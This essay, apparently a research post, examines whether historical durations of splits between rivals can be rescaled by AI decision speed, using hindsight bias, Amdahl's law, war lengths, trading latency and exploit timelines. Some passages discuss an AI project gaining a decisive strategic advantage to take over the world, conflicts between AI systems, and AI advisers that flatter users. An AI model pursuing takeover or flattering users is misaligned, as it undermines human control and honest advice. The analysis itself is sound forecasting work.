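Fischhoff accepts that an outcome can legitimately teach people something about how likely it was, so the other two experiments asked for judgements that the outcome should not affect. In one, 80 students were told an outcome and asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. This task is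 close to a historian's, since it involves working out what other people could have known before the event.

Just before Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, people in a related study estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

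FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Still, researchers have found hindsight bias in many other experiments and real-world settings over fifty years, and warning people about it does little to reduce it. The direction of the bias seems fairly secure, but its size in professional historians who spend years on a case is unknown.

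The propaganda study of 1952 looks like the first sign of the Sino-Soviet split to someone who knows that Nixon later went to Beijing, but informed people could see such signs at the time and reach the opposite conclusion. ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA* reports that in 1955 Allen Whiting, the China scholar who would later advise Kissinger, listed the disagreements between the two powers and judged that they did not threaten the alliance. Zagoria argued in the early 1960s that the powers' shared ideology would hold the alliance together, whereas Lüthi argues, "with the advantage of hindsight", that it drove them apart.

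A small bias in probability can produce a large error in dates. Suppose an opening counts as visible once a well-informed observer would have given a lasting split a 50 percent chance, and hindsight leads the historian to overstate that observer's estimate by nine percentage points. If the true estimate was rising by three points a year, the historian will date the opening three years too early. If it rose by 30 points in a year, as it might have done in 1960, the error is less than four months. Hindsight therefore distorts a date less when it rests on a sudden event than when it rests on a gradual drift.

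Hindsight probably makes openings that nobody used harder to see. In Fischhoff's first experiment, students who believed that one outcome had happened were more likely to rate the others as impossible. A chance that a government missed may likewise look as if it never existed. If so, historians will overestimate how long exploited openings lasted and omit some unexploited ones, which adds to the length bias already in the record.

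### What archives can recover

Historians don't have to rely on people's memories of what they believed. They can check dated documents, which don't change when their authors learn the outcome. In February 1962, for example, the US intelligence agencies put the chances of avoiding an open split that year at "no better than even".

Archives can also show whether outsiders judged a split correctly at the time. Steven Levine, in the 2010 forum, thinks Lüthi's archival research largely confirms the best analyses of the early 1960s, which relied mainly on close reading of Soviet and Chinese publications. Lüthi objects that Zagoria reached the opposite conclusion about ideology. But they are talking about different things. An outsider could see that the quarrel was serious and still misjudge whether the alliance would survive it. A third party thinking of making an offer needs to know both how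 serious the quarrel is and whether the alliance will survive.

Memoirs are no substitute for archival files, but the files have limits too. The Chinese Communist Party's central archives remain closed to scholars, and some crucial Russian collections were open only from mid-1992 until April 1993. Even with full access, historians would struggle to judge sincerity. Radchenko doubts that Mao's close associates could tell when he believed what he was saying about ideology and when he was using it against opponents. If they couldn't, it may be impossible to establish when Chinese insiders knew that the Sino-Soviet conflict was beyond repair.

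Official papers can also misrepresent what the analysts who wrote them thought. According to Ford, senior CIA officers softened drafts that stressed the discord, and one analyst who refused to recant got a bad report and left the office. A historian who relied on the finished estimates would date the analysts' awareness too late, while one who looked only for early warnings would date it too early, because someone in any large bureaucracy will have predicted almost any outcome. The safest method is to collect all the forecasts from a given year, including the wrong ones, and ask what someone who read them all would have believed.

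### Usable time

These dates let us calculate the usable time, L − (n + d + a), which is the length of the opening minus the time needed to notice it, decide and act. All four terms must use the same starting date. If the opening for Washington began in February 1956, n is just under 5 years, because the intelligence agencies reached their confident judgement in December 1960. If the decision to approach Beijing dates from the summer of 1969, d is almost 9 years, and a, the time from then until Nixon's visit, is about 2.5 years. The total delay is 16 years. With 1989 as the end, L is 33 years and the usable time is 17.

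If the start date is March 1969 instead, L falls to 20 years, but the delay falls to 3, since Washington had noticed the split long before. The usable time is again 17 years. Most of the apparent nine years of indecision disappears, because on this dating there was no opening to decide about until 1969. For a past case, then, the disputed start date doesn't affect the usable time, but the end date does. If the opening closed with Nixon's visit, the usable time is zero whichever start date one picks.

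The cancellation fails if the length of the split and the delay come from sources that date the split's start differently. Subtracting a 3-year delay, based on the diplomatic record of 1969–72, from the 33-year length given in a history of the split leaves 30 usable years, almost double the right answer. Forecasters are especially likely to make this mistake because they want to combine the length of an old opening with the delays of a new third party. A government that needed only one year to notice, decide and act would have had 32 usable years in the Sino-Soviet case on the 1956 dating and 19 on the 1969 dating. Only the 19-year figure covers a period in which Beijing was likely to respond.

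To average usable time across a whole reference class, a forecaster should first subtract the delay from the length of each split, counting any split shorter than the delay as zero. For the five splits in the earlier example, subtracting a three-year delay from the average length gives 1 usable year, but the true average is 2. Almost all of that true average comes from the longest split, so the forecaster should also report the share of splits that leave any usable time. That share will fall if splits become shorter while the third party's delay stays the same.

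## Can a historical duration be divided by the rivals' speed of decision?

A historical duration can be divided by the rivals' speed of decision only if everything that determined its length speeds up by the same factor. The calculation divides T, the length of a past opening, by s, the number of times faster the new rivals decide. But rival governments also spend time moving troops and building weapons, and some of their quarrels end only after a leader dies.

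### Where dividing by speed works

Engineers routinely divide durations by a speed factor, because they can't wait fifteen years to find out whether a part lasts that long. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a washing machine bearing. At eight loads a week, half of these bearings fail within 12 years. An engineer who runs the machine 14 times as often, at 112 loads a week, can expect half to fail within about 10 months. In general, the lifetime in the test is the normal lifetime divided by an acceleration factor, which is the same formula as T/s.

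The division works for the bearing because the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace. Escobar and Meeker describe several products that don't behave like this. A toaster needs to cool between uses, so testing it without a break can change how many uses it survives. Some parts of copying machines survive more copies when the machine prints faster. Other products also deteriorate in standby, and running them more often doesn't speed up that deterioration. In a test of light-emitting diodes, the harshest combination of heat and current caused a new kind of failure. Engineers who included those results got physically impossible estimates of how long the diodes would last in normal use.

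Dividing a historical duration T by s, the number of times faster that AI systems make decisions, is right if rivals typically settle their differences after a certain number of offers, threats and replies, however fast these come. There is little reason to think that the Sino-Soviet split worked this way. Mao's successors began the reconciliation a few years after his death, and faster communication between Moscow and Beijing would not have made him die sooner. If his hostility kept the split going, much of its length depended on his health, which has no obvious counterpart in an AI system. A forecaster would have to subtract that part of the historical duration before dividing.

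The size of the factor is another worry. Escobar and Meeker cite the reliability specialist R. A. Evans, who accepted acceleration factors of 10 but thought that "factors much larger than that tend to be figments of the imagination". Evans also warned that having no other way to get an answer doesn't justify an accelerated test. He was writing about manufactured products, which engineers can at least run at two or three different speeds, whereas nobody can rerun the Cold War faster to check whether the split would end proportionally sooner.

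### When only part of the process speeds up

A better model divides only the part of the opening that depended on how fast the rivals decided. Write f for that share. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before, so the new length is

T[(1 − f) + f/s].

Suppose an opening lasted 36 months, and the rivals spent 24 of them deliberating and 12 on physical action, such as moving forces or building factories. Then f, the share of time spent deliberating, is two-thirds. If the new rivals decide 1,000 times faster, the deliberation shrinks to about 18 hours, but the physical action still takes 12 months, so the opening lasts about a year. Dividing all 36 months by 1,000 gives about 26 hours, which is too short by a factor of more than 300.

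Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the gain from speeding up one part of a computation is limited by the share of time spent on that part. The total speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f), which is three in this example, however fast the rivals think.

| Share of a 36-month opening that depends on decision speed | Rivals 10 times faster | Rivals 100 times faster | Rivals 1,000 times faster |
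|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6 months | 11 days | 26 hours |
| 99% | 3.9 months | 22 days | 12 days |
| Two-thirds | 14.4 months | 12.2 months | 12.0 months |

If rivals decide ten times faster, it hardly matters whether deliberation took up all of the opening or 99 percent of it. If they decide a thousand times faster, the opening is 11 times as long with 99 percent deliberation as with 100 percent. Predicting the opening for very fast rivals therefore requires a very precise value of f, the share of the opening taken up by deliberation, and nobody seems to have estimated f for any real split.

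Suppose that humans need 24 months to notice the opening, decide and act. In the historical case, that left them 12 months of usable time. With faster rivals, under the mixed model, the opening closes after about 12 months, halfway through the human response. Humans who could respond in six months would still have about six months left, but under simple rescaling even a two-day response would come too late. Preparing to respond faster is therefore worthwhile if the mixed model is right, but nearly hopeless if the simple one is.

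Under the mixed model, a forecaster also can't convert the average of several historical splits in one step, because each split needs its own conversion. If deliberation took up half of the 4-year split in the earlier example and 95 percent of the 12-year split, then with rivals that decide a thousand times faster, the first would last about 2 years and the second about 7 months.

### Whether the slow part has to happen

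All of this assumes that the rivals must deliberate and then act before the opening can close, which may be wrong. Suppose instead that an opening closes as soon as the rivals negotiate a settlement or one defeats the other by force. The two events are independent, each has the same constant chance of happening in any month, and the average opening lasts 36 months. Either one alone would then take 72 months on average. If negotiation becomes 1,000 times faster and war stays as slow as before, the average opening lasts 72/1,001 months, or a little over two days.

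The slowness of war has almost no effect on how long this opening lasts, because the rivals can settle without fighting. Physical action prolongs an opening only if the rivals can't reconcile without it. Two AI systems that could settle by exchanging messages might do so within days. If each insisted on inspecting the other's data centres first, the opening would last at least as long as the inspections. Escobar and Meeker give a similar warning about products that can fail in several ways, since a test may speed up one kind of failure much more than another.

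Even necessary steps may not stay slow. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks shared by people and machines. In one case, machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Progress then becomes 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's formula gives only 1.5 times, because it doesn't let plentiful work of one kind partly make up for a shortage of another. If infinitely capable machines also take over a quarter of the human tasks, progress speeds up at most fourfold, and if they take over 90 percent, up to 225-fold. These figures measure research progress per dollar, so they can't be applied to diplomacy. But they show how strongly the speedup depends on the share of work that stays slow and on whether anything can replace that work.

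Having more AI workers is also different from having faster ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds, each of which depends on the one before. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator for testing changes, can shorten later rounds. AI rivals might likewise cut the 12 months of physical action by replacing field trials with simulations, so the 12-month figure describes rivals that decide at machine speed but still build as slowly as governments.

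### A conversion that its author partly withdrew

The closest worked precedent for rescaling a political duration is about technological leads. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) asked how far ahead of its competitors an AI project would have to be before it could take over the world. A lead that large is a "decisive strategic advantage". Following a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Kokotajlo assumed that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

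Kokotajlo began by claiming that a 30-year lead would have been enough for a decisive advantage in the industrial era. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the whole world of 1910. He divided the 30 years by 10 and by 100, which gave a lead of 0.3 to 3 years. He thought that an AI project could plausibly get that far ahead and stay there, because the people keeping the secrets would still be human, so leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its first bomb. He put the chance that some project or AI would gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

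In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew the argument that a leader would probably keep its lead for a few years. He had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas that the leader has and its competitors lack, and the clock time the competitors need to get to where the leader is now.

Kokotajlo explains the difference with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents projects that rely only on their own discoveries. In practice, a project gets many of its new ideas from public research, and Kokotajlo supposes that the leader gets 90 percent of them this way. This is like a strong wind that supplies 90 percent of the first car's acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The distance between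 them then grows only slightly while both cars go much faster, so the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

In a hypothetical race, the leader is 90 ideas ahead and its competitor gains 30 ideas a year, so the competitor is three years behind. If both innovate ten times faster, the competitor gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90-idea lead amounts to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 900 ideas. For this reason, Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of faster innovation like this would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the 20th century.

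He kept two of his other claims: that a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common today. He still found the conversion plausible. But in the discussion under the review, he called his model "a bit janky" and wished he had data showing that the lead needed had shrunk in step with the pace of new ideas. The part of his argument that most resembles rescaling therefore remained untested.

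The correction may also be incomplete. A reader suggested that leaks and spying could lag behind technology, which would help a leader keep its secrets. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinkage. In the discussion of a later essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter expects leaks to become much rarer once AI systems have replaced the people who know the secrets. If so, leaks and spying would slow down while research sped up, and no single value of s could describe both.

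People measure an opening, like a lead, in clock time, although something else may determine how long it lasts. Suppose two AI systems have to settle issues that would take human negotiators 24 months. If the systems negotiate ten times faster than people, dividing gives 2.4 months. But if their speed also doubles every month, they finish in 1.4 months. A forecaster who divides only by the starting speed will overestimate how long the opening lasts.

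Like the two cars moving further apart, the systems might find more and more to disagree about, yet still reach a settlement sooner because they work through each disagreement faster. A deepening quarrel therefore doesn't guarantee a long opening.

### Uniform and uneven acceleration

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In their scenario, the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

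If literally everything had sped up tenfold, the same events would have followed, because Kennedy would have thought ten times faster too and his 20 minutes would have felt like more than three hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the danger in whatever stays slow. In their second version of the experiment, technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the deliberations over Cuba, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course. That is one participant's guess, but it concerns the same problem of having less time to decide without being able to think faster.

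The same distinction applies to the 36-month opening with a 24-month human response:

| What becomes 1,000 times faster | Opening | Human response | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Everything, including the humans | 26.3 hours | 17.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Everything the rivals do | 26.3 hours | 24 months | None |
| Only the rivals' deliberation | 12 months | 24 months | None |

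If everything speeds up, humans can do as much in 8.8 hours as they previously did in 12 months, and the opening is still one and a half times as long as the response. If only the rivals' deliberation speeds up, the opening lasts 12 months but is only half as long as the response. The ratio of opening to response determines whether humans can use an opening, so it may be more useful to forecast than the number of months. In the historical cases, the third party and the rivals were all governments and worked at roughly the same pace, so a ratio taken from those cases will be too favourable to humans if only the rivals become faster.

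MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the real acceleration to be uneven. They think AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. They also expect people to struggle to make decisions fast enough to keep up.

### Could AI advisers speed up human decisions too?

If AI makes the rivals faster, it might also speed up the people trying to exploit their rivalry. An AI adviser could watch for signs of a split, compare possible offers and draft them within minutes. In this example, humans take 24 months to respond and the opening closes after 12, so AI has to remove more than half of the human delay to leave any usable time. Suppose humans spend 16 months noticing and analysing the split, and 8 on votes, talks with allies and moving equipment. An adviser that makes the analysis 100 times faster cuts the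 response to just over 8 months, which leaves almost 4 usable months. If the proportions are reversed, the votes, talks and moving of equipment alone take 16 months, and the response would come too late however fast the adviser is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI advisers could help significantly, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that much. Procurement rules or worries about data privacy may keep officials from using the best systems. Officials with access may distrust the advice or follow it only when they like it. Politicians already choose human advisers partly for their loyalty. An AI adviser could also confirm whatever its user believes, which would speed up the decision without improving it.

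The latest tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provide some evidence on whether AI can supply the judgement as well as the speed (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which of two hostile AI systems to side with also requires judgement, and nobody could check the answer quickly. But models are improving fast enough that this weakness may not last.

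AI research offers a rough measure of how much AI can speed up a human organisation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one of the leading AI companies. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the result (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

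A doubling of speed could mean that AI did half of the work almost instantly and left the other half as slow as before, in which case the organisation has already reached its limit. AI may instead have made all of the work twice as fast, and the organisation could then go on speeding up. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which counts against the first possibility. Even so, a government that became twice as fast would need 12 months instead of 24, and would be ready just as the opening in the example closed. Most governments would probably gain less than an AI company, whose staff build the tools and have strong reasons to use them.

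Governments could also take some of the slow steps before an opening appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A government could also decide in advance what would count as evidence of a split between AI systems, who may approve an offer and what the offer may contain. If those decisions would otherwise take 14 of the 24 months, making them early cuts the response to 10 months and leaves 2 months of usable time. But officials would have to choose their response before they knew which systems had split, or over what.

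## What happened to durations when competitors became faster?

Some durations became much shorter and others barely changed. Gaps between the prices of two linked securities closed about 14 times faster in 2011 than in 2005, after trading firms had spent heavily on speed. Wars between states show no trend in length from 1823 to 2003, even though communication advanced from horses and sailing ships to satellites. These are stand-ins for splits between powers, because nobody seems to have measured how long splits lasted before and after competitors became faster.

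### Diplomacy by telegraph

The electric telegraph, which spread from the 1840s, was probably the largest jump in speed diplomats had ever experienced. *Under the Wire* (Nickles 2003) studies how they coped. Messages that had taken weeks or months now took less than a day, as the CIA historian Steury (2004) notes in a review of the book. Foreign ministries sent instructions more often and demanded more reports, and ambassadors lost much of their freedom to act alone.

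Two of Nickles's cases are disputes between Britain and the United States that predate the first lasting transatlantic telegraph cable. On 16 June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend trade restrictions that had angered Americans for years. The United States declared war two days later, weeks before the news could arrive. In November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US warship stopped the British mail steamer Trent and seized two envoys of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. Britain demanded their release and prepared for war, but each letter took well over a week to cross the ocean, and the United States gave the men up about seven weeks after their capture. Slow mail may have led to war in 1812 and helped to prevent it in 1861.

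Nickles concludes that faster disputes encouraged statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed towards war when a crisis developed quickly. According to Steury, the public had previously tended to form an opinion only after a crisis was over. Dividing a duration by speed ignores these effects, because it assumes that the same quarrel reaches the same end sooner. At a faster pace, an opening that would have closed with a reconciliation might close with a war instead.

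Steury also gives an example in which faster communication hardly mattered. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks to send Serbia an ultimatum, although it could telegraph any capital in Europe within a day. Its leaders had to win over the Hungarian prime minister, then waited for the French president to finish a visit to Russia. The crisis lasted 30 days from the assassination to the declaration of war on Serbia, compared with about 48 for the Trent affair. Messages had become at least ten times faster, but the crisis was only a little over a third shorter. Two crises with different causes can't establish a rate, but the difference in length was far from proportional to the difference in message speed.

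Governments also used the new technology less than they could have. In 1866 the US secretary of state, William Seward, sent his first enciphered telegram to France over the new transatlantic cable and learned that it had cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. Frank Mallett, an American consular official in Budapest whose superiors had told him to save money, sent his warnings of war by letter on 13 July 1914. The letter reached Washington on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war. A forecaster who assumed that diplomacy would move as fast as the telegraph would have overestimated how much it sped up.

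The telegraph is therefore limited evidence about what AI might do. It made messages faster, but ministers thought no faster, and their cabinets still had to meet. AI systems would speed up the thinking as well, and diplomatic history contains no case of that.

### Have wars become shorter?

Wars are a convenient stand-in for splits because scholars have dated hundreds of them. freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026) uses Correlates of War, a standard dataset, to analyse wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. The median war lasted 139 days and the mean was 408. Durations ranged from four days for the 1969 Football War between Honduras and El Salvador to 3,734 days for the second phase of the Vietnam War. The analyst, a self-described amateur in military history, plotted length against starting date and found no real trend towards shorter or longer wars.

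The exercise was meant to forecast the length of the war on Iran, which began in February 2026 and had by then lasted 74 days. Of past wars that lasted at least that long, half ended within 261 days of their start, and the 80 percent prediction interval ran from 95 to 1,752 days. The upper end of the forecast is about 18 times the lower end, even though the cases are well dated. The approach is close to the reference class method described earlier.

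Correlates of War counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Short wars tend to kill fewer people, so the dataset leaves out many brief clashes and is biased toward longer wars. If modern weapons help short wars reach the threshold, recent wars should look shorter than old ones even without any real change in duration, but the data show no such trend.

Levy, in *War in the Modern Great Power System*, goes back further. From 1495 to 1975, he finds, wars between great powers became rarer but more serious "in every respect but duration". The political scientist Joshua Goldstein, in *Data Analysis 3*, a chapter of a book on long cycles in history, reproduces Levy's dated list of 119 wars. In 64 of them great powers fought on both sides. Subtracting the first year of each of these wars from its last gives the following lengths:

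| Great-power wars that began in | Number of wars | Mean length | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 27 | 5.2 years | 3 years |
| 1600–1699 | 17 | 5.9 years | 5 years |
| 1700–1815 | 11 | 8.1 years | 8 years |
| 1816–1975 | 9 | 2.2 years | 3 years |

Great-power wars became shorter after 1815. The earlier wars lasted about 6 years on average, almost three times the later mean, and Goldstein also describes the later wars as shorter. But wars had been getting longer for three centuries before 1815, and the median duration after 1815 is the same as in the 16th century. This is compatible with Levy's conclusion, since a rise followed by a fall needn't produce an overall trend.

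Nine wars are too few to support much of an explanation. The dates are also coarse, so a war that began and ended in the same year counts as lasting zero years. The list splits the Thirty Years' War into four wars, and counting it as one would raise the 17th-century mean from 5.9 to 7.2 years.

Even if the shortening is real, faster communication is not an obvious cause. The three wars on Levy's list that began in the 1820s all ended in the year they started or the next, before any government had an electric telegraph. None of them was between great powers, but wars with a great power on only one side shortened in much the same way, from a mean of 4.0 years up to 1815 to 1.3 years afterwards. Much of the shortening therefore seems to have come before the jump in communication speed. It was also proportionally smaller than that jump, since a message that took a day instead of a month travelled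 30 times faster.

The death tolls help explain why faster fighting need not mean a shorter war. The great powers lost about 1.9 million soldiers in battle over the twelve years of the Napoleonic Wars. In the First World War they lost about 1.9 million a year. If the same number of deaths had been enough to exhaust them, the later war would have ended in about a year. It lasted four years because governments could also raise and equip larger armies. AI systems may likewise have more resources for a conflict, as well as using them up faster.

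### Gaps between prices

Financial markets provide much better measurements. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) studies a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York, both of which track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute or an hour, but not over a few milliseconds, because a price jump in Chicago takes time to reach New York. In that interval, a trader can buy whichever is cheaper, sell the other and keep the difference.

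To time these openings, Budish and colleagues tracked the spread

S = P(future) − 10 × P(fund),

where P is the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, and the factor of 10 is there because a share of the fund follows a tenth of the index. An opening began when S had moved so far from its recent average that a trader could pay the asking price for one security, accept the bid price for the other and still expect a profit. It ended in the first millisecond when this was no longer possible.

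The median opening lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, apart from a rise during the financial crisis of 2008. The number of openings depended almost entirely on how much prices were moving. Competition here only changed how fast a trader had to be to collect the profits, although, as *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero 2015) points out, one might expect it to eliminate easy profits. If conflicts among AI systems behaved similarly, faster systems would leave just as many openings, each just as valuable, but only parties that could act in time would be able to use them.

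Budish and colleagues left out openings that lasted 4 milliseconds or less. Light needs about that long to travel between Chicago and New York, so no technology could have exploited them. Excluding them is sensible for measuring what traders compete for, but it raises the median duration, probably by more in the faster years, so the full set of openings may have shortened by more than a factor of 14.

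The distance between the two cities also limits how short an opening can get. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. A one-way signal then took about 6.5 milliseconds, so the median opening of 2011, at 7 milliseconds, was scarcely longer than the journey. Most of the gain since 2005 must have come from faster computers and software, and little of that kind of delay was left to remove. If somebody in one city had to react to news from the other, even the fastest machines could not shorten the opening below about 4 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel between them. Amdahl's law therefore applies even in the case most favourable to dividing durations by speed.

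Later research gives much smaller numbers, but they measure something else. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange concerning 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these records include failed orders, such as an attempt to buy shares that somebody else had just bought. An event counts as a race if at least two participants went for the same shares at the same price, at least one succeeded, at least one failed, and the second acted too soon to be responding to the first. The fastest reaction in the data took 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), not counting the time the exchange needed to process the first message.

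The most common race length was 5 to 10 microseconds, the median was 46 and the mean was 79. These figures measure the time between the first success and the first failure, not how long the opportunity existed. The two studies timed different things, so the difference between the 7 milliseconds of 2011 and the 5 to 10 microseconds of 2015 doesn't show that openings became about a thousand times shorter. In about 4 percent of the London races, the message that arrived second won because the exchange's computers vary slightly in how long they take.

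### Software flaws

A third set of durations comes from computer security, where analysts measure how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its disclosure. The website Zero Day Clock gives a median of 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018, 68 for 2021, about 5 for 2023 and zero for 2025. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European cybersecurity law, repeats the calculation with a European database and gets 202 days for 2021, 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. The European series does not independently confirm the first, because 99.8 percent of its entries also appear in an American government catalogue that Zero Day Clock relies on. Zero Day Clock dates exploitation from the first public sign of a working attack, while the European series uses the day the flaw entered the catalogue.

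Security companies' averages also fell, but their starting points differ by a factor of about twelve. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant measured a mean of 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. Flashpoint's mean fell from 745 days in 2018 to 44 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*.

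Some of the decline comes from the way such lists grow. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) argues that almost nobody was tracking exploitation in 2018. If a catalogue adds an old flaw years later and the analyst treats that date as the date of first exploitation, the delay looks much longer than it was. Delays for recent flaws look shorter than they will turn out to be, because the slowest cases are still missing. By the middle of 2026, a flaw disclosed in January 2025 could not yet have shown a delay of two years.

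Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* that for 2,401 of 3,756 exploited flaws, the date of the earliest evidence of exploitation was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Across all sources, 1,041 of the dates fell on days when somebody had added or imported a backlog. Excluding those dates, flaws whose first evidence of exploitation came after disclosure had a median delay of 298 days. That figure covers flaws of every age, so it doesn't contradict a median of zero for 2025, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of cases and dates.

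The decline in durations is probably real, because it holds under both dating rules and for flaws disclosed after the American catalogue began. But it is weak evidence about AI. *Certifying Ghosts* notes that most of the decline came between 2018 and 2023, before general-purpose AI agents could do this work.

The mean in the Google series has since fallen below zero, to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. On average, exploitation now begins before a repair is available. Greater speed alone could shorten the earlier 63 days but could not make the figure negative. The order of events has changed because attackers increasingly find flaws themselves instead of waiting for someone to announce them. Something similar could happen in a split between AI systems. One rival might notice the conflict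 and deal with it before any human learned of it, and the opening would then close before the third party could begin to respond.

A process can speed up unevenly. In many intrusions, one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell by a factor of about 1,300 because the first group had started installing the second group's tools during the break-in, not because the criminals were making decisions that much faster. Meanwhile, the median time that intruders of all kinds stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14 in the latest year. For espionage it was 122 days, since spies gain by staying hidden and have no reason to hurry.

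Repairs also remain slow. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites research in which flaws stayed open for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after someone had detected an attack on them. Mosk also studied large American firms that had early access to an AI model unusually skilled at finding flaws. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms without access, but took about as long as before to repair each one.

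### Who can end it, and what they are waiting for

A price gap closes as soon as one trader acts on it. That trader doesn't need anyone else's agreement and waits only for information. The gap therefore lasts about as long as the fastest participant takes to react, so it gets shorter when reactions speed up. It also gets shorter when more participants join. If ten traders each take 100 milliseconds on average to react, with independent and exponentially distributed reaction times, the first will react after 10 milliseconds on average.

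Both governments must usually be ready to stop before a war ends, unless one side destroys the other. Suppose each takes 100 days on average to become ready and then stays ready, with the times again independent and exponentially distributed. Both will then be ready after 150 days on average. The wait lasts until the slower side is ready, so speeding up only the faster side would shorten it very little.

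Governments also wait for different things. They have to call up, move and supply soldiers, and they wait for elections, for allies, or for evidence that the enemy is weakening. The First World War ended in what Goldstein calls mutual exhaustion, and faster communication doesn't by itself make an army run out of men or shells sooner. It can shorten the pauses between these steps, which is perhaps why the telegraph affected crises somewhat more than wars.

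The contrast between markets and wars therefore has less to do with whether the competitors are machines or humans than it seems. Human traders would also have closed a price gap as fast as they could react, and automated armies would still have to wait for fuel. To judge how far an old duration will shrink, a forecaster needs to know how many parties must act to end the situation, and whether they spend the time reacting or waiting for something that faster thinking can't speed up.

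### Which would a contest among AI systems resemble?

A rivalry between AI systems would probably have both fast and slow parts. One rival can close an opening for humans on its own by refusing to deal with them, and an AI system could decide to do that in less than a second. A reconciliation needs both rivals, and any physical inspections they insisted on would slow it down. If they were fighting over chips, power stations or factories, the conflict could last as long as those took to build or capture, and humans might have something to offer throughout.

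For a forecaster, wars are therefore the better guide when the rivals would still have to wait for something physical after they had finished thinking. If they would have nothing left to wait for, the price gap is more informative.

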